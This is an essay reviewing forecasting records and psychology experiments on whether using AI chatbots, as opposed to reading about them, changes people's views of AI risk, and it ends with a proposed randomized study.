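The forecasts from 2022 that can be scored have done badly. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compares its tournament's answers with what happened on 38 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three language and mathematics benchmarks, the superforecasters gave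 an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. People who expected slower progress in 2022 and still expected it after GPT-4 were therefore wrong about these tests, and Hinton and Bengio were right to move towards earlier dates.

That does not show that they changed their forecasts by the right amount. In the same data, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to how large they thought the long-term risks were. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he has not, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09, which will hardly distinguish between the two groups.

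Forecasts from 2026 do not settle the question either. At the end of July, Metaculus forecasters gave August 2028 for the easier question, as their 2023 forecast of January 2026 had already passed. For the harder question they gave October 2032, only a year later than in the spring of 2023. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a new panel using a more demanding definition: AI that is better than the top tenth of professionals at every mainly non-physical job. Assuming that it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The Metaculus date for the harder question falls about a decade before the end of Hinton's and Bengio's range, while the panel's dates fall four to seven years after it.

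## Does using an AI system change what people believe about its risks?

Forecasting records cannot separate the effect of using GPT-4 from the effect of reading its test scores. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people either to use a chatbot or only to read about it, then asking everyone how dangerous they think AI is.

Several studies have used part of this design. Psychologists have tested whether vivid messages persuade people better than plain ones, and whether people treat a risk differently after experiencing it themselves. In newer trials, researchers measured people's beliefs after they wrote or talked with an AI system.

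### Vivid messages

Research on vividness gives some idea of how much using ChatGPT could have changed Hinton's and Bengio's views if it only made facts they already knew vivid. Psychologists call information vivid when it is concrete, emotionally interesting and close to the person in time or place. In a typical experiment, half the participants get a message with a photograph or one person's story, and the other half get a similar message with a diagram or statistics.

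Vivid messages seem to persuade people less than most would expect. In 1982 the psychologists Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and called the effect "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and reached a slightly more positive conclusion. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and intentions by 0.39. The attitude result means that a random person who got the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. Without the most extreme results, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

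The experiments had conflicting results. In one, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. Vividness also changed attitudes less on unpleasant topics, such as HIV testing, than on pleasant ones, such as a product for sale, so it may have less effect on attitudes toward AI catastrophe.

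Blondé and Girandola also describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, although the vivid messages had not changed their attitudes any more. People can therefore be wrong about what persuaded them, and much of the evidence about Hinton and Bengio consists of their own accounts of what changed their minds.

The average effect is so small that vividness alone is a doubtful explanation for changes as large as theirs. But about four in five of the experiments used students, and most of the messages were advertisements or health warnings, which cannot answer questions. Someone using a chatbot chooses what to ask and can learn from the reply.

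### Reading about a risk and meeting it

People who experience a risk sometimes make the opposite choice from people who read about it. For the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

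One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. In each problem, the students who had pressed the buttons chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was.

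Much of the explanation is that the students did not press the buttons very often. They pressed a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each button. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven presses 48% of the time, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. Hertwig and colleagues also considered whether people give too much weight to the latest results.

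Psychologists disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap. If they do, as Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006, the students may have reasoned sensibly from what they had seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that small samples are only part of the explanation. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, report systematic differences over a dozen years of research between people who read and people who try things out, although both groups could in principle end up knowing the same things.

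Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. A person who uses a chatbot every day without harm is like a student who keeps pressing a button without seeing the large loss, so by analogy they should become calmer about the danger than someone who reads experts' estimates. Hinton and Bengio became more worried because they were sampling what the machine could do. A short trial often misses a chatbot's occasional failures, so the same few weeks of use could lead someone to overestimate a system's abilities and fear rare accidents too little.

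People who have lived through extreme weather report stronger belief in climate change, as *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes. One storm is weak evidence about the global climate, and decades of temperature records were already public, so this finding is consistent with the view that encounters make known trends feel real. But researchers cannot assign people to a storm, so they have to compare people who were hit by storms with people who were not, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as where they live.

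### An imitation of experience

Ashkinaze and colleagues built a program that lets researchers assign people a simulated experience. Each participant describes their own life, and the program writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts it. The participant then continues the story while a language model suggests the next few words. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story began with a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack had disabled satellites.

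Some participants instead read a story by experts on the same issue. Others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. People who wrote about the risk felt closer to it than those who read the experts' story, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The difference was larger when they were compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, at 0.80 and 0.90.

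The researchers measured closeness with questions such as how clearly participants could imagine the cuts affecting them personally. Bengio says he lacked this closeness when he first accepted Russell's argument. The program also had the largest effect on people who had felt the issue had little to do with their lives.

The effect on opinions was less consistent. People who had written about the satellite attack supported satellite security more strongly than readers of the experts' story, by 0.54 standard deviations. For science funding, the difference was 0.16. Compared with people who had done the unrelated writing, it was 0.10, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Participants who knew more about science funding hardly changed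 their opinions.

Feeling close to a danger is different from thinking it likely. A made-up story about a satellite attack is no evidence that one is coming, but it can still teach people something true. Several participants realised for the first time how much they relied on satellites, for instance to pay by card. Others resisted the story, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

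The experiments also do not measure fear of AI. Participants used a language model as a writing aid, but the dangers they wrote about had nothing to do with it.

### A month of conversation

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured a belief about AI itself. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same underlying model, but the researchers adjusted its internal workings to make some versions warm and eager for friendship and others cold and formal.

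After the month, people who had talked to the warm versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by about 5 percentage points, though most participants still thought it was not. Their impression that AI seems conscious rose by 11 points. They also saw their chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points.

The warm versions were no more capable than the cold ones. Users rated them as no more helpful, and a separate check found that the adjustment barely affected the coherence of the model's writing. People's beliefs about what AI is therefore depended on its manner, which is poor evidence of consciousness. This looks like the Eliza effect in a controlled experiment, and it supports the view that encounters with chatbots can mislead people. The finding applies only partly to Hinton and Bengio, who said they were impressed by the system's ability to explain jokes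 or to reason.

Believing that AI is conscious is also different from believing that it is dangerous. Someone who comes to see a chatbot as a friend may fear it less.

Among another 1,506 people in the trial who talked to a chatbot only once, the warm versions raised belief in AI consciousness by just 0.88 points, which could be due to chance. If repeated use matters this much, Bengio's months with ChatGPT are a likelier cause of a lasting change than Hinton's few jokes. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. They also asked the single-conversation group their final questions a month later, when a brief effect could have faded. And because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it cannot show how a month of use compares with none.

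### An hour of argument

Hinton and Bengio were also reading, talking and reasoning about AI in 2023, and arguments may have changed their minds more than using AI did. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour.

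*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely the audience thought AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer was 50% before the event and 70% after it.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so moving up one range from 40–60% raised the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

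How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

There was no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an hour of anything else, or because they were asked twice. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and began with much higher estimates than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Of roughly 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand, and 40 of those did not answer afterwards. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the rise is overstated.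 Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, a group closer to Hinton and Bengio. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, which was roughly Bengio's position before 2023. Many did not know the basic arguments. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term covers Hinton's argument that a machine with almost any aim would benefit from more control.

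People who knew such ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research. But existing worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers. The links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

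Field's survey included a small experiment similar to the one needed here, but it tested the effect of reading about AI, not using it. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages and asked for their opinions before and after. One passage was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance, and these two passages had similar effects.

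He thinks this may show that experts have settled views that are hard to shift. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. A common rule of thumb is that an experiment comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. The average effect of vividness on attitudes is 0.31, which would require about 170 people per group. Only 87 people reached the last part of Field's survey, or about 22 per passage, which is only enough to detect an effect of about 0.85. Asking the same people before and after makes smaller effects easier to detect, but the experiment could still have missed an effect of average size.

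### From laypeople to the pioneers

Two of these studies found that people who already knew a subject changed their minds less. If that pattern holds for AI, a chatbot should have changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds less than the public's. But in 2022 both were experts on neural networks and knew some other parts of the subject much less well. Hinton had mostly ignored arguments about existential risk, so on that question he may have been closer to the newcomers at Harvard than to the experts.

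Experts may also learn better from cases than from figures. Hertwig and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors made good use of how common diseases were when they had learned this from their own patients, but not when they were given it as numbers. Hinton might similarly have learned more from seeing PaLM explain a joke than from a table of its scores. But doctors see hundreds of patients, and Hinton may have tried only a few jokes.

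The studies measure average effects, so even if using a chatbot has almost no effect on the average expert, it could have had a large effect on Hinton and Bengio. Their change of mind is also little evidence of how chatbots affect experts in general, because they drew attention partly for having changed their minds so much. Thousands of AI researchers tried ChatGPT that winter, and few people wrote about those whose views didn't change.

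The studies also lasted between a few minutes and a month, and most participants had nothing at stake. Hinton and Bengio had their careers and reputations at stake, and they have held their new views for years.

### The experiment that would settle it

The experiment would need a new model that few people have used, which a company could lend to outside researchers before release. Each participant would first write down when they expect human-level AI and how likely they think a catastrophe would be if it arrived. They would also make predictions that could be checked within a year, such as the best score on certain tests.

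The organisers would then divide the participants at random into three groups:

- **Users** would work with the model for a month on tasks they chose themselves, including some that they expected it to fail.
- **Readers of results** would receive only the test scores and the developer's technical report.
- **Readers of transcripts** would receive the same documents and everything that one of the users had typed, with the model's replies.

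Everyone would answer the original questions again at the end of the month and six months after that. The basic comparison would be between people who used the model and people who read the published measurements. If both groups changed their forecasts by the same amount, using the model would have added nothing to reading the measurements.

The transcripts help to explain any difference. If encounters give new information, people who read the transcripts should change their minds about as much as the users, because they have seen the same answers. If encounters mainly make known facts feel real, the users should change their minds more. The comparison is imperfect because only users can ask follow-up questions when an answer surprises them.

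Checking predictions against what happens would show whether the users had been misled. If the users shorten their forecasts more than the others, and their predictions for the next year are also more accurate, the encounter improved their judgement, either by informing them or by correcting an earlier bias. If their predictions are no better, or are worse, the encounter probably misled them. The organisers could also ask participants beforehand how they would change their forecasts if the model passed a particular test, which would reveal the mistake that Carlsmith found in himself.

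An experiment with three groups would need about 500 researchers in total to detect an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At Field's response rate of about 10%, the organisers would have to invite 5,000. Detecting an effect of 0.17 would take nearly 1,700 participants and more than 16,000 invitations. A study that large would be difficult but possible, since AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023.

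Participants would still know which group they were in, and colleagues would talk to one another. Predictions about next year's test scores are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can check in time. The experiment would also be too late to study the encounters of 2022 and 2023. Few AI researchers can now be new to chatbots, so it would measure the effect of a better model on people who had already used several, a smaller surprise than the one Hinton and Bengio described.
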